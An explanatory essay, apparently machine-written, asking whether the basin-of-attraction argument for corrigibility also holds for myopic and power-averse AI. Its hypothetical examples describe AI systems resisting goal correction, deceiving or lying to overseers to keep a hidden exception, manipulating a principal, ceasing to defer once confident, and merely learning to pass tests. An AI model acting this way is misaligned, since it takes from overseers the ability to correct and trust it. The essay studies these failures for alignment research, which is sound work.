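# Does the basin-of-attraction argument for corrigibility extend to myopia and power aversion?

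## What it would mean for an AI to correct its own deviations

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to help its overseers, the people entitled to correct it, notice and correct its faults, including faults in its goals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a roughly corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible over time, so its designers would not have to get the disposition exactly right at the start. Researchers have proposed other limited properties as safeguards for a first powerful AI, including myopia, an indifference to anything beyond the near term, and power aversion, an unwillingness to gain more control or resources than a task needs. It is an open question whether a rough version of either would also improve over time, stay the same, or get worse.

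Suppose that a company trains an AI to write software and wants it to care only about the task in front of it. After training, the AI still cares slightly about later tasks, so it sometimes builds a tool that the current job does not need because the tool will make next week's jobs easier. The company then asks the AI to help design its successor. (A successor is any agent that results from self-modification, retraining or the building of a new system.) The AI helps choose the training examples and writes part of the code that scores them. It could use this position to remove the flaw, so that the successor cares only about the current task. It could also pass the flaw on unchanged, or help produce a successor that looks much further ahead than it does.

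### Corrigibility, myopia and power aversion

Much later work on corrigibility starts from the definition in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). Under this definition, a corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new agents, so any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

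Some accounts of corrigibility require less than this. The basic requirement in the *Corrigibility* reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, is only that the agent not interfere with correction. The entry treats rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button as part of a stronger form, which designers might not want if they prefer an AI that stays passive about its own shutdown. *Simplifying Corrigibility* drops the requirement about successors, arguing that designers can get that result better by changing the agent's end goals directly. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) is more demanding, since its ideal agent regards itself as a flawed tool and concentrates on empowering its principal (the person it serves) to fix it. If this agent finds a refrigerator door open, it decides to close the door because the waste can't be undone, and it checks with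 the principal whether that was right.

How surprising Christiano's claim is depends on the definition of corrigibility. Under Soares and colleagues' definition, an agent that knowingly built an incorrigible successor would not itself be corrigible, so part of the claim is true by definition. An agent that merely doesn't interfere, however, could build any kind of successor. Christiano means active corrigibility. He wants AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI and helps ensure that his later systems do the same.

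The case for corrigibility as a first target is that programmers are unlikely to specify complex goals perfectly on the first attempt, and an AI that accepts correction lets them try again. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, contrasts this target with the far larger one of encoding all of human morality.

A myopic AI gives little or no weight to anything after a short horizon, such as the present step or the present episode (one complete run at a task). The usual measure is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies value for each step of delay. If each step is a task, a benefit of 1 that arrives k tasks from now counts for γ^k. If the tasks go on indefinitely and each offers the same benefit, all the later ones together count for γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the present one. At γ = 0 the later tasks count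 for nothing, and the agent is perfectly myopic. They count for a ninth as much as the present task at γ = 0.1, which can stand for the software AI above, and nine times as much at γ = 0.9.

Myopia appeals to safety researchers because many dangerous plans involve giving up reward now for reward later. For example, an AI might deceive its overseers in training so that it can act freely later. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes the hope that an agent that doesn't care about the future would have no reason to do this, along with several ways the hope could fail. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which a coding agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. An agent that cares about its later reward can write tests that are easy to cheat. Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic thinking from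 myopic training, because a developer can reward an AI only for short-term results and still end up with an AI that cares about the long term. The software AI is myopic in the relevant sense if it cares only about the short term, however it came to do so.

A power-averse AI has a standing preference or rule against gaining control, resources or influence beyond what a task needs. More resources help with almost any goal, so an AI with faulty goals would by default tend to gather them, and an AI that refrains leaves people able to deal with its other faults. The technical literature has a closely related idea called low impact. Nayebi's design includes a low-impact term that extends Attainable Utility Preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The design has separate terms for deference to humans and for preserving their access to the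 off-switch, so Nayebi evidently does not rely on deference to produce low impact.

These properties are modest in the sense that none of them requires engineers to write down human values in full. Joe Carlsmith defends a similar modesty in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He expects much of the safety that comes from an AI's motives to rest on something like a principled refusal of rogue behaviour, and less on the AI caring about the same long-term outcomes as people do. But Soares and colleagues included a condition about successors in their definition of corrigibility, and the plain definitions of myopia and power aversion have no such condition. This difference matters for the software AI, because whether a myopic or power-averse agent would care what its successor is like needs a separate argument.

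### Self-modification and the preservation of goals

An AI can modify itself, in the broad sense, without editing its own code. It can influence its training, for instance by behaving as its trainers wish so that they leave its goals alone, and it can build a successor or help others build one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of the environment it acts on, and has versatile enough means of acting, can in principle modify itself.

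*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the best-known account of what an agent would do with this ability. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained why a narrow ban on self-editing would achieve little. An AI with a built-in revulsion at changing its source code might build proxy agents to run the modified computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change only that.

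Omohundro's central argument is that an agent will usually resist changes to its goals. An agent chooses actions by how well it expects their results to serve its current goals, and it assesses replacing a goal in the same way. After the replacement it would work for the new goal, which is usually a loss by the standard of the old one. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess, and someone who tries to make it care about checkers too. Suppose the robot now expects to play 100 games of chess a day, and that after the change it would play 60 of chess and 40 of checkers. The changed robot would value all 100 games, but the current robot makes the decision and values only the 60 games of chess, so it resists the change.

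Soares and colleagues consider an agent whose programmers meant to give it the goal U* but gave it U by mistake. The agent may be intelligent enough to discover the mistake and still have no reason to accept the correction, because switching to U* scores badly according to U. By default, it has a reason to prevent the switch, if necessary by deceiving the programmers.

Omohundro lists three exceptions. If an agent's goal refers to the goal stored inside it (for example, that the stored goal should have the value zero), the agent may do best by changing the stored goal. An agent with little storage to spare might delete parts of its goal that it expects never to use. And an agent in conflict with others can gain by acquiring a real desire to retaliate, since the desire deters attack once the others know of it. Omohundro regards goals about goals as an obscure case, but Christiano thinks they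 will be typical of powerful AI, because overseers have preferences about whether an AI protects its goals from modification, and an AI that acts on its overseers' preferences will act on those too.

The argument also assumes that the agent foresees what a modification will do and judges it by its current goals, a condition that Everitt and colleagues formalise. It further assumes that the agent's present goals extend past the moment of change. An agent that does not care what happens tomorrow has no motive of this kind to protect tomorrow's goals. A related question is whether the agent's preferences are time-consistent, meaning that the later agent ranks the remaining options as the earlier agent did. Omohundro's chess robot has time-consistent preferences as long as nobody tampers with it. If preferences shift merely because time has passed, the earlier agent may have a reason to bind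 the later one.

### Lapses and wrong standards

Whether an agent has reason to correct a deviation depends on whether the deviation violates the agent's own standard. A lapse is an act that falls short of that standard. If the agent has a wrong standard, meaning one that differs from what the designers meant, it sees no fault in following it.

Suppose a shop owner tells her assistants to give customers honest advice. Tom believes in honest advice, but one day he talks a customer into an expensive guarantee because he earns commission on it. He is ashamed afterwards and asks the owner to take him off commission. His colleague Martin has come to think that a good assistant sells as much as possible. He talks customers into guarantees every day without guilt, and teaches a new trainee to do the same. If the owner explains what she wanted, Martin may conclude that she doesn't understand business.

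Tom asks for the change because he cares how he will behave on later Saturdays. A man who felt the same shame and saw the fault just as clearly, but did not care about his future conduct, would have left things as they were.

Omohundro's account in effect covers both assistants. He describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy and gaining nothing by its own values. He expects a self-improving AI to look for such irrationalities in itself and remove them where this doesn't take too many resources. He also expects it to guard its utility function, the part of it that ranks outcomes. This kind of self-improvement therefore corrects an agent's lapses and makes it better at following its standard, but it preserves that standard even if it is wrong.

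For the software AI, either diagnosis could be correct. It may care only about the current task and build unneeded tools out of a habit left over from training, in which case the tools are wasted effort by its own standards. Or it may value the next task at a tenth of the present one, in which case some of the tools are worth building, and it would think a successor with a discount factor of 0 neglected something of value. An engineer who saw only the tools could not easily tell which was true. The same two diagnoses apply to power aversion. An AI that accepts a rule against keeping things like an administrator's password, but forgets to hand one back, has lapsed. An AI whose rule covers passwords and money but not influence over people can follow the rule perfectly and still gain power that its designers never meant it to have.

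The line between a habit and a goal may be blurred in a real system. Omohundro points out that designers may encode goals implicitly, somewhere in a complicated algorithm, and that a system will try to make its goals explicit before it modifies itself. Until it has done so, there may be no definite answer about whether a slight concern for later tasks is a habit or a goal. Corrigibility raises a different complication, because a corrigible agent's standard refers to what the overseer wants. Christiano's argument depends on the possibility that such an agent will treat its own mistaken picture of those wishes as a fault to fix.

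### What can happen to a deviation

An agent that shapes its successor can treat its own deviation in four ways. The software AI has a discount factor of 0.1 where its designers wanted 0. It may repair the deviation by giving its successor a discount factor of 0, preserve it by giving 0.1, or enlarge it by giving a higher number. At 0.9, for example, later tasks together outweigh the present one by nine to one. Or the AI may be indifferent to what its successor cares about and leave the discount factor to the training data, the engineers' choices and whatever else affects the result.

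A deviation can grow even if the AI doesn't want it to. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek et al., 2020) presents a mathematical model in which imperfect optimisation alone can make alignment deteriorate exponentially through self-modification. An AI that is indifferent to its deviation can look just like one that wants to keep it, since both leave it alone until someone else intervenes. An AI that wants to keep 0.1 has a reason to obstruct engineers who try to bring it down to 0. An indifferent AI has no such reason, which helps the engineers if they know about the flaw, but it also has no reason to resist if an accident of training pushes the number up.

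A ball pushed to one side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. On a flat table, it stays where the push leaves it, and repeated knocks make it wander. On top of a dome, the slightest push sends it rolling away. The bottom of the bowl is a stable attractor, a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. The basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the ball ends up there. A dent the width of a coin also has a stable attractor at its bottom, but its basin is tiny, so whoever places the ball must be very accurate. Christiano claims that corrigibility has a broad basin.

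Reflective stability is a weaker notion. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, call a property of an AI reflectively stable if the AI preserves it when given the choice to modify itself. They examine whether alignment must be reflectively stable before people can safely delegate useful intellectual work, including alignment research, to AI. But a designer who has only roughly achieved a property also needs to know whether the AI would correct the remaining error. For example, an AI that preserves its discount factor of 0.1 has a reflectively stable trait but no tendency to move towards 0.

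## The argument that rough corrigibility improves itself

Christiano argues that a roughly corrigible AI would help reduce its own remaining errors. By default, an agent passes its preferences on to the agents it builds. If it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, Christiano expects the distortion to persist in its successors, or to grow if they also fail to pass on their values correctly. But a corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly.

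### Christiano's argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. The agent aims at what its overseer prefers, which includes the overseer's preferences about the agent.
2. The agent knows that its picture of those preferences is imperfect.
3. The agent can predict that the overseer would want the picture to improve.
4. The agent therefore builds successors that share the overseer's preferences, and does not copy its own distorted version of them.

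Suppose the software company had aimed for corrigibility instead of myopia. The engineers want the AI to ask before it deletes any file. The AI has learned to ask before it deletes customer data, but it wrongly believes that nobody minds about test files. When it helps design its successor, it is trying to do what the engineers want, and it knows that it learned their wishes from a limited number of cases. So instead of writing training examples that teach its own rule, it asks the engineers to judge some new cases, a few of which happen to involve test files, and trains the successor on their answers. The successor learns to ask before deleting test files as well, even though the AI never knew that its own rule was wrong.

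An AI that simply valued customer data might behave the same way on most days, but it would have had no reason to ask the engineers for their opinion about test files, because that opinion has no bearing on its goal.

The successor starts with a better picture than the AI had and has the same reason to improve that picture. Many different starting errors can therefore lead to the same result, which is why Christiano speaks of a broad basin. He compares agents that must pass on their values exactly to someone walking on a balance beam, who could fall off at any moment. Corrigible agents are more like someone walking at the bottom of a ravine, who will stay on the right path unless something throws them into a completely different part of the landscape.

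This matters for Christiano's research programme, in which developers build powerful agents by combining weaker ones. The agent's values may drift a little with each combination. As long as the drift isn't large enough to disrupt corrigibility, the agent will keep trying to correct it. Developers can therefore concentrate on the failures that would push the agent out of the basin.

Christiano concedes that this picture is simplified, since some changes that are small in the space of all possible minds would still send the agent off course. He thinks designers can choose a kind of agent whose likely successors stay in the basin, and he proposes act-based agents, a partly myopic design that follows the overseer's short-term preferences. His claim is therefore that the basin is broad with respect to likely errors, which is weaker than claiming that it is broad in every direction.

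### Resisting drift and completing the definition

The image of a basin covers two claims, which participants in a 2020 LessWrong discussion distinguished. They included the AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah and a forum user called Vaniver. As Vaniver put it, one claim is that an already corrigible AI will stay corrigible, because it will notice and correct changes that would make it less so. This would make corrigibility a stable attractor. The other claim is that a partly corrigible AI will help its designers complete their definition of corrigibility, because they want a more corrigible AI and it is trying to do what they want. This would make the basin broad.

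Either claim could be true without the other. An AI with a slightly wrong definition of corrigibility might protect that definition as carefully as an ideal AI protects the right one, which would make the basin tiny. Or an AI might help its designers finish the definition in the laboratory, then drift away from it years later after learning things nobody foresaw.

Another participant gave an example of a flaw that is easy to remove. If an AI follows instructions only when people ask politely, its engineers can politely ask it to turn itself into an AI that follows all instructions. The same participant compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. If the probe reprograms itself whenever it receives the right signal, the engineers can change almost anything about it, including the programming language in which it takes orders. But if they accidentally send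 software that doesn't work, the probe will not respond to any later signal.

Vaniver was more doubtful that the basin is broad than that the attractor is stable. A broad basin would have no dead ends near the target, but Vaniver suspected that there are many, where a plausible rough definition never gets corrected. Shah replied that the number of ways to go wrong proves little about an agent that chooses its own changes. Most ways of handling a drinking glass would break it, but people don't conclude that all the glasses in their house are broken. Shah agreed that it is much less obvious how accurate the first definition has to be. His intuition was that an intelligent agent with a definition that is 95 per cent right will help its designers get to 100 per cent.

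### What the agent aims at

The argument then depends heavily on what counts as 95 per cent right. Byrnes imagined an AI whose goal is always to do what its supervisor wants, except that it doesn't want to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The frogs will almost never come up, so the AI seems more than 99.9 per cent corrigible. But if its supervisor tries to remove the exception, the AI will work against her, because without the exception it might one day let the frogs die out.

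The AI that insists on politeness probably deviates far more often than the one with an exception for frogs, but its engineers can correct it with one sentence because it has no reason to preserve that insistence in future versions. The other AI does have a reason to preserve its exception. The premise that the agent aims at what its overseer prefers can therefore hold for nearly all of an agent's behaviour and still fail when someone tries to correct it.

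Christiano excludes one kind of agent for a similar reason. Suppose an AI accepts correction only because this usually promotes the long-term values it shares with its overseer. If its values differ even slightly from the overseer's, correction will sometimes do harm by the AI's standard, and Christiano expects the AI and the overseer to become adversaries. His argument covers agents that accept correction because the overseer wants them to.

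Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), builds on this point in *0. CAST* (2024), where he recommends training an AI for corrigibility alone. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", and the 2025 paper of nearly the same name is a later version. If developers train an AI to be both corrigible and ethical, its crude version of ethics may give it a reason to resist correction, just as the frogs did. Under his proposal, the AI would treat any other goal as a means of serving its principal. He expects obedience, caution and even low impact to follow from this single aim.

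Harms illustrates why few other goals would have a basin. An AI that cares 60 per cent about paperclips and 40 per cent about staples will keep both desires even while it makes only paperclips, just as Omohundro's chess robot keeps its single desire. But an AI with a 60 per cent desire to want only paperclips and a 40 per cent desire to want only staples will quickly turn itself into one that wants only paperclips. Harms thinks that almost all goals are like the first AI's, and that goals change on their own only when they are partly about what to want. Corrigibility is such a goal because a corrigible AI wants to become whatever its principal wants it to be.

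This also suggests that the basin might not include AIs that are only slightly corrigible, since they may get rid of their corrigibility to protect their other values. A largely corrigible AI lets its principal change it in most situations, including in ways that make it more corrigible. In Harms's version, the AI's creators make most of the repairs. They have to understand corrigibility and want more of it, while the AI helps them or at least doesn't resist.

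Harms doubts that Christiano's agents would be corrigible in this sense. He imagines an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences but overrates the importance of happiness. If it reveals this flaw, people may correct it, which could lead to a future that is less happy and therefore worse by the AI's flawed standard. On Christiano's account, people want to know about such flaws now, so an agent that concealed one would have misread their present preferences. That answer works only if the agent gives more weight to their wish to be told than to its mistaken idea of what is good for them.

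Wei Dai grants that the agent aims at its overseer's preferences but asks whether those preferences are good. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), he points out that the overseer and the AI together form an agent whose values may be distorted. The overseer might overrate the values of a contemporary ideology, or prefer advisers who confirm what she already believes. A perfectly corrigible AI would serve her faithfully, and the result could still be bad. To conclude that such an AI is safe, one also has to assume that people's values lie in a basin of attraction, so that they would correct such distortions over time. But if such a basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could benefit from it too, and corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

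One reply to Dai was that the basin around human values may be thick in some directions and thin in others. People who are wrong about a particular value may still have sound methods for finding mistakes, and those methods could remove errors faster than they add them. Another reply was that corrigibility at least avoids locking in the wrong values permanently. Dai wasn't convinced, because an overseer who dislikes hearing objections might lock them in herself.

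Dai's objection is about whether Christiano's ravine leads somewhere good. It doesn't settle whether a roughly corrigible AI becomes more corrigible. Similarly, working out whether perfect myopia is worth having wouldn't show whether an imperfectly myopic AI becomes more myopic.

### What the agent knows about its overseer

Christiano's agent also has to know that it may be wrong about the overseer's preferences. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen regards something like this as the core of MIRI's original idea of corrigibility. An AI that understands it may be flawed will avoid extreme actions and let its designers fix it. According to Gillen, the hard part is making this understanding last as the AI learns more about the world and removes flaws from its own thinking.

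Suppose the software AI has asked the engineers about deletions a hundred thousand times and now predicts their answers almost perfectly. When an engineer tells it to stop a deletion, it may conclude that she has made a mistake and would agree with the deletion if she thought about it. The more accurate its predictions become, the less reason it sees to defer to her. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

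A commenter on Gillen's essay thought that a good reasoner would not have this problem in any harmful form. The commenter argued that even a very confident AI can be changed by new evidence, and should look for a hypothesis it has missed if people object so strongly that its current view would require a one-in-a-billion coincidence. The commenter accepted that the AI would eventually stop deferring to an overseer who kept changing her mind for no reason. Gillen answered that such an AI behaves corrigibly only until it has learned enough, whereas corrigibility is supposed to survive mistakes in how the designers set up the AI's goals.

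The reply seems to leave a gap, because an AI looks for the hypothesis it has missed only if its way of learning about preferences is sound, and a designer could get that wrong. Christiano's account relies less on the AI's doubts. His agent switches off when the overseer presses the button because she wants it to at that moment, whether or not the agent has learned anything from the button. Doubt matters more when the agent designs a successor, because an agent that thought its understanding of her preferences was complete would see no harm in copying that understanding into the successor.

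Gillen notes that Harms's proposal gives up the AI's built-in sense that it may be flawed. Harms thinks this is acceptable because the principal wants the AI to remain open to correction, and the AI will respect that wish. Gillen sees a tension because the human and the AI work together on the next version, and only the human's wishes prevent the AI from "fixing" it in its own way. The AI could therefore gain by encouraging the human to make certain mistakes. Harms relies on a strict preference against manipulation to prevent this.

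The agent must also predict that its overseer would want its picture to improve. Christiano thinks such predictions are easy. An AI doesn't need an accurate model of a person to predict that she wants a robot to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, objected that such judgements may be easy only for humans. Christiano replied that it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to devise one that does. An AI clever enough for strategic deception should therefore be able to see that its overseer would object to being deceived.

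This seems right, but a deceptive AI would make the same prediction and use it to avoid getting caught. The prediction leads to repair only if the AI already aims at what the overseer prefers. Christiano also limits his claim mostly to situations like those the AI met in training. He grants that an AI that has learned to be corrigible may fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility alone does not protect against such failures.

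### Whether self-monitoring survives learning

Byrnes mainly objected to the claim that a corrigible AI would resist drift. He would accept that the AI stays corrigible if engineers had a perfect meter for corrigibility and corrected the AI whenever the reading fell. They have no such meter, because a corrigible AI and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons and get the same score. The argument therefore relies on the AI to monitor itself. The AI has to understand what corrigibility is, want to be corrigible, and understand itself well enough to stay that way. But an AI that learns is always changing. Some changes might escape its notice, and others might weaken its monitoring or distort its idea of corrigibility.

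Byrnes told a story to show how this could happen. A corrigible AI tends to adopt its supervisor's attitudes to other people. After reading a psychology textbook, it realises how devastated she would be if anything happened to her best friend. Then it reads in a book on consciousness that when she empathises with her friend, a little shadow of the friend exists in her brain. The AI gradually comes to care about the friend too. It wonders what it would do if the supervisor tried to hurt her friend, and decides to help the supervisor with everything except that. If she later asks it to obey her without exception, it will keep the exception and lie about it.

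The AI would have seen this exception as a fault before it read the books, but afterwards the exception is part of its standard. Self-monitoring would have had to catch the change before it happened or while the AI still disapproved of it. Byrnes said he wants to still care in ten years about reducing suffering, but wouldn't know how to guarantee this, even with full access to his own brain, unless he stopped thinking and learning.

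Shah thought the worry was reasonable but not specific to corrigibility. For example, an AI that wants to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, change itself to enjoy it, and end up working constantly for no pay. He also expected goals to become more stable as agents become more intelligent. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain is in trouble, but an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them.

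Byrnes agreed that drift threatens other goals too, but objected that people cite the basin as though it solved the problem. He also pointed out that an AI might become dangerous before it is clever enough to keep its goals stable. He considered, as one remedy, a separate monitor that never learns and can veto changes to the rest of the AI, like a stored copy of his present self that wakes up every few years to inspect what he has become.

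Shah's reply is a good answer to the claim that corrigibility is especially fragile, but it gives little assurance that a corrigible AI will stay corrigible. It also means that drift through learning is no reason to prefer myopia or power aversion to corrigibility. A corrigible AI at least has a motive to tell its overseers what might change it. Whether a myopic or power-averse AI would have the same motive is a separate question.

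### Whether anyone can find and repair the fault

Gillen's criticism starts from the possibility that an agent may sincerely want to build a better successor but not know how. He thinks engineers working with a roughly corrigible AI would quickly fix every problem they could detect, and that progress would then stop before they reached the important ones.

He compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship. The builders can test the ship as often as they like, but only on a lake, and it has to survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The tests soon reveal leaks, high drag and poor handling under some loads. Once the builders fix these, the ship passes every test, but most of the difficulty is still ahead. The builders have to estimate how much stress a storm would put on the ship and how much damage salt, sea life and minor collisions would do. They can test the strength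 of each part separately, but they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to know how strong each part should be.

In Gillen's comparison, the storm corresponds to the state of an AI that has helped run ten large research projects. By then it has designed improvements to itself, learned to avoid its common mistakes and thought hard about why it does what it does. These conditions can expose motives that earlier tests could not. For example, an AI might seek the approval of an imaginary overseer, but consult her only when it believes she knows more than it does. It will look deferential while it knows less than people do, then stop consulting the overseer once it knows more, although nobody has changed its goal.

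Gillen adds that machine learning makes repair harder. When engineers see bad behaviour, the easiest response is to train the AI on examples of it until the behaviour stops. This may remove the cause, or it may only teach the AI to pass the test, in which case the engineers have lost their evidence of a cause that is still there.

A roughly corrigible AI would like to warn its designers, but its help is limited because it has not been through those ten projects either and has to guess what they will reveal. Gillen accepts that better tools for inspecting AIs would raise the chance of success somewhat, but he still considers this path to corrigibility nearly certain to fail. He reached this judgement by working through how an AI could pass every available test and still go wrong later, and he calls his estimates very rough.

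One commenter asked about an AI that is beginning to run into a problem and can still report it. Gillen agreed that this could happen, for example if the AI slowly came to doubt that its overseer knew more than it did. But he thought that most such changes are sudden, just as people usually realize all at once that they don't endorse a habit. Another commenter replied that people keep habits long after they stop endorsing them, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen found the religious comparison fair. Human overseers would then be like a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, which sometimes works.

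Much of this disagreement is about how quickly an AI's motives would change, and neither side offers evidence on that. Gillen's objection is also compatible with most of Christiano's account of motives. The AI in Gillen's example may want its overseers to be better informed, but the flaw survives because neither the AI nor its overseers can notice it in time.

### Harms's revision

Gillen persuaded Harms. In his original proposal, Harms had already named a pressure that might work against the basin. Training makes an AI generally competent, and competent agents learn to protect themselves from interference. The AI might apply the same habit to its principal's corrections. Harms said he didn't know whether this pressure or the pull of the basin would be stronger.

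In November 2025 Harms conceded that the image of a basin had made the task look easier than it is. How close two minds are depends on how one measures the distance. If the measure is how corrigibly they behave, an almost corrigible AI is near the target by definition. But engineers change an AI's parameters or design, and a small change there can greatly change how corrigible it is. A small gain in corrigibility can also require a large change to the AI. Harms imagines a case in which no neural network could be perfectly corrigible, although some could come close. Such an AI would seem to be well inside the basin, but improving it further would require building an almost entirely new mind, which could easily land outside the basin. He also accepted that, without a much better theory of how minds work, engineers will run out of visible faults long before the AI is robustly corrigible.

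Harms withdrew his mathematical definition as well. He had wanted the AI to maximise its principal's power, roughly the extent to which outcomes follow the values that the principal's actions express. In a simplified form, the definition takes two sets of values at random, v and v′, and averages the quantity

v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)).

Here f(a, b) is the outcome the AI produces for a person whose real values are a and whose actions express b. Both outcomes are scored by v. The subtracted term is meant as a baseline, in which the person's actions express v′ instead of v.

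Suppose that v assigns 1 to the best outcome, 0 to a neutral one and −1 to a ruined world, and that an ideal outcome under v′ is neutral under v. An AI that always follows the person's actions scores 1 − 0 = 1. An AI that follows them only when they don't match the person's real values, and ruins the world when they do, scores 1 − (−1) = 2, so it ranks higher under the definition. Since people's actions usually match their values, this second AI would ruin the world in practice, and Harms notes that it could easily begin by making itself incorrigible.

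Harms had thought this definition nearly captured corrigibility in simple cases, and as far as he could tell, none of the researchers who read it had noticed the flaw. The case supports Vaniver's suspicion about dead ends near the target. An AI that pursued the formula would have no reason to report the error, because it would use the formula to judge what counts as an error.

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best available target. He considers it much simpler than human values and believes designers are more likely to recover from a near miss. In a debate with Gillen that Liron Shapira hosted in the same month, Harms opposed any attempt to build superintelligence now and described corrigibility as probably the least stupid thing to train a powerful AI towards. He said it might leave people with five problems to solve instead of six. Gillen agreed that corrigibility is a very good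 target but objected to trying to reach it by finding and patching errors. In a forum comment, Harms describes the basin as a hope that an AI near corrigibility will cooperate when people try to fix the faults left by training.

In reviews of *0. CAST* from around January 2026, one reviewer called the basin an imperfect metaphor for an advantage that is real but weaker and less reliable than the image suggests. The reviewer attributed the shortage of visible faults to current training and testing methods, and was more optimistic than Harms that some of those methods would generalise. Another reviewer thought the brittleness was real, because it would be hard to train an AI out of a slightly different notion of its principal's power. No experiment could settle the matter then. Harms had said in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, that essentially no empirical work on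 his proposal had followed.

### Conditions for a property to repair itself

Christiano's argument gives a roughly corrigible agent a motive to improve, and the strongest objections concern whether it could keep that motive and act on it. For another property to improve itself in the same way, five conditions would have to hold:

1. The standard points outside the agent. The AI that asked about deletions was trying to do what the engineers wanted, so their answers could show that its rule was wrong. An AI whose standard is simply its own present preference has nothing to compare that preference with.
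2. The agent treats its own version of the standard as fallible. If it is certain that it already knows what its overseer wants, it will copy its errors into its successor with a clear conscience.
3. The agent cares what its successor is like. Without this concern, it could know exactly what is wrong with itself and do nothing about it.
4. The agent can detect the fault, alone or with help. It has to do so while it still regards the fault as one, which the AI in Byrnes's story failed to do.
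5. Someone can act on the agent's report. This may be the agent itself or its engineers, but they need to know how to remove the cause of the fault. If they only know how to remove the symptom, the successor may inherit the fault and show no sign of it.

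## Whether a myopic agent wants its successor to be myopic

A perfectly myopic agent seems to have no reason to care what its successor is like, because the successor acts later. An imperfectly myopic agent cares slightly about later tasks, and a more patient successor might do them better, so the agent may not want its successor to be myopic. Its choice of successor depends on how its concern falls off with time.

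### How much each decision values each reward

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a notation for comparing different kinds of myopia. An agent makes a numbered series of decisions, and each step brings a reward. A generalized objective gives each decision n its own function f_n, where f_n(i) is the weight on reward i in decision n. The agent at step 2 can therefore disagree with the agent at step 1 about how much the reward at step 3 matters.

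Demski uses "absolute myopia" for an agent that chooses each output only to maximise the very next reward. He also suggests a broader definition, under which an objective is myopic whenever its decisions don't share a single set of weights. He doesn't think myopia is necessarily a mistake. For example, people who build a prediction system want it to make each prediction as accurate as it can, rather than spoil one to make later ones easier.

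The table shows six kinds of myopia in this notation. The numbers here and below are made up, except in examples attributed to a named author.

| Kind | f_n(i), for i ≥ n | Decision 1's weights on rewards 2, 3, 4 | Decision 2's weights on rewards 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Episodic myopia (episode ends after step 3) | 1 until the episode ends, then 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
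| Moving window of two steps | 1 if i is n or n + 1, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Exponential discounting (γ = 0.1) | γ^(i − n) | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 1, 0.1, 0.01 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 1/(1 + i − n) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Present bias | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves every choice unchanged. In the exponential row, each of decision 2's weights is ten times decision 1's, so the agent has the same preferences about later rewards at both decisions. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights at each later step are a multiple of its original weights on the remaining rewards. They also prove that an agent loses little if its weights are only slightly inconsistent,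 perhaps because of rounding errors.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the length of the delay, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind. Let w(k) be the weight on a reward k steps away. At decision 1, rewards 2 and 3 have weights w(1) and w(2). At decision 2, they have weights w(0) and w(1). The two decisions agree on every trade between these rewards only if w(2)/w(1) = w(1)/w(0). The same comparison for later rewards shows that each step of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, the discount factor γ. The underlying reason, according to *Being serious about non-commitment*, is that with a constant discount rate, an agent's preference between two plans doesn't depend on how far off they are.

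A fixed deadline is also time-consistent because it depends on the date rather than the delay, so the two decisions agree in the episodic row.

### Absolute and episodic myopia

An absolutely myopic agent gives no weight to anything its successor will do. Suppose the software AI has reached its engineers' ideal and cares only about the current task. If it could improve its result on this task by 0.1 by replacing itself afterwards with an agent that plans years ahead, it would do so rather than give up the 0.1 to keep its successor myopic. It would make any other change to its successor for the same gain, including one that made the successor care about something other than software.

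Engineers can change a myopic AI's goals without a struggle, as long as the change doesn't interfere with its current task. But the AI doesn't care whether its successor is myopic, so unless it gets an immediate reward for doing so, it won't warn them that a planned change would make the successor less myopic.

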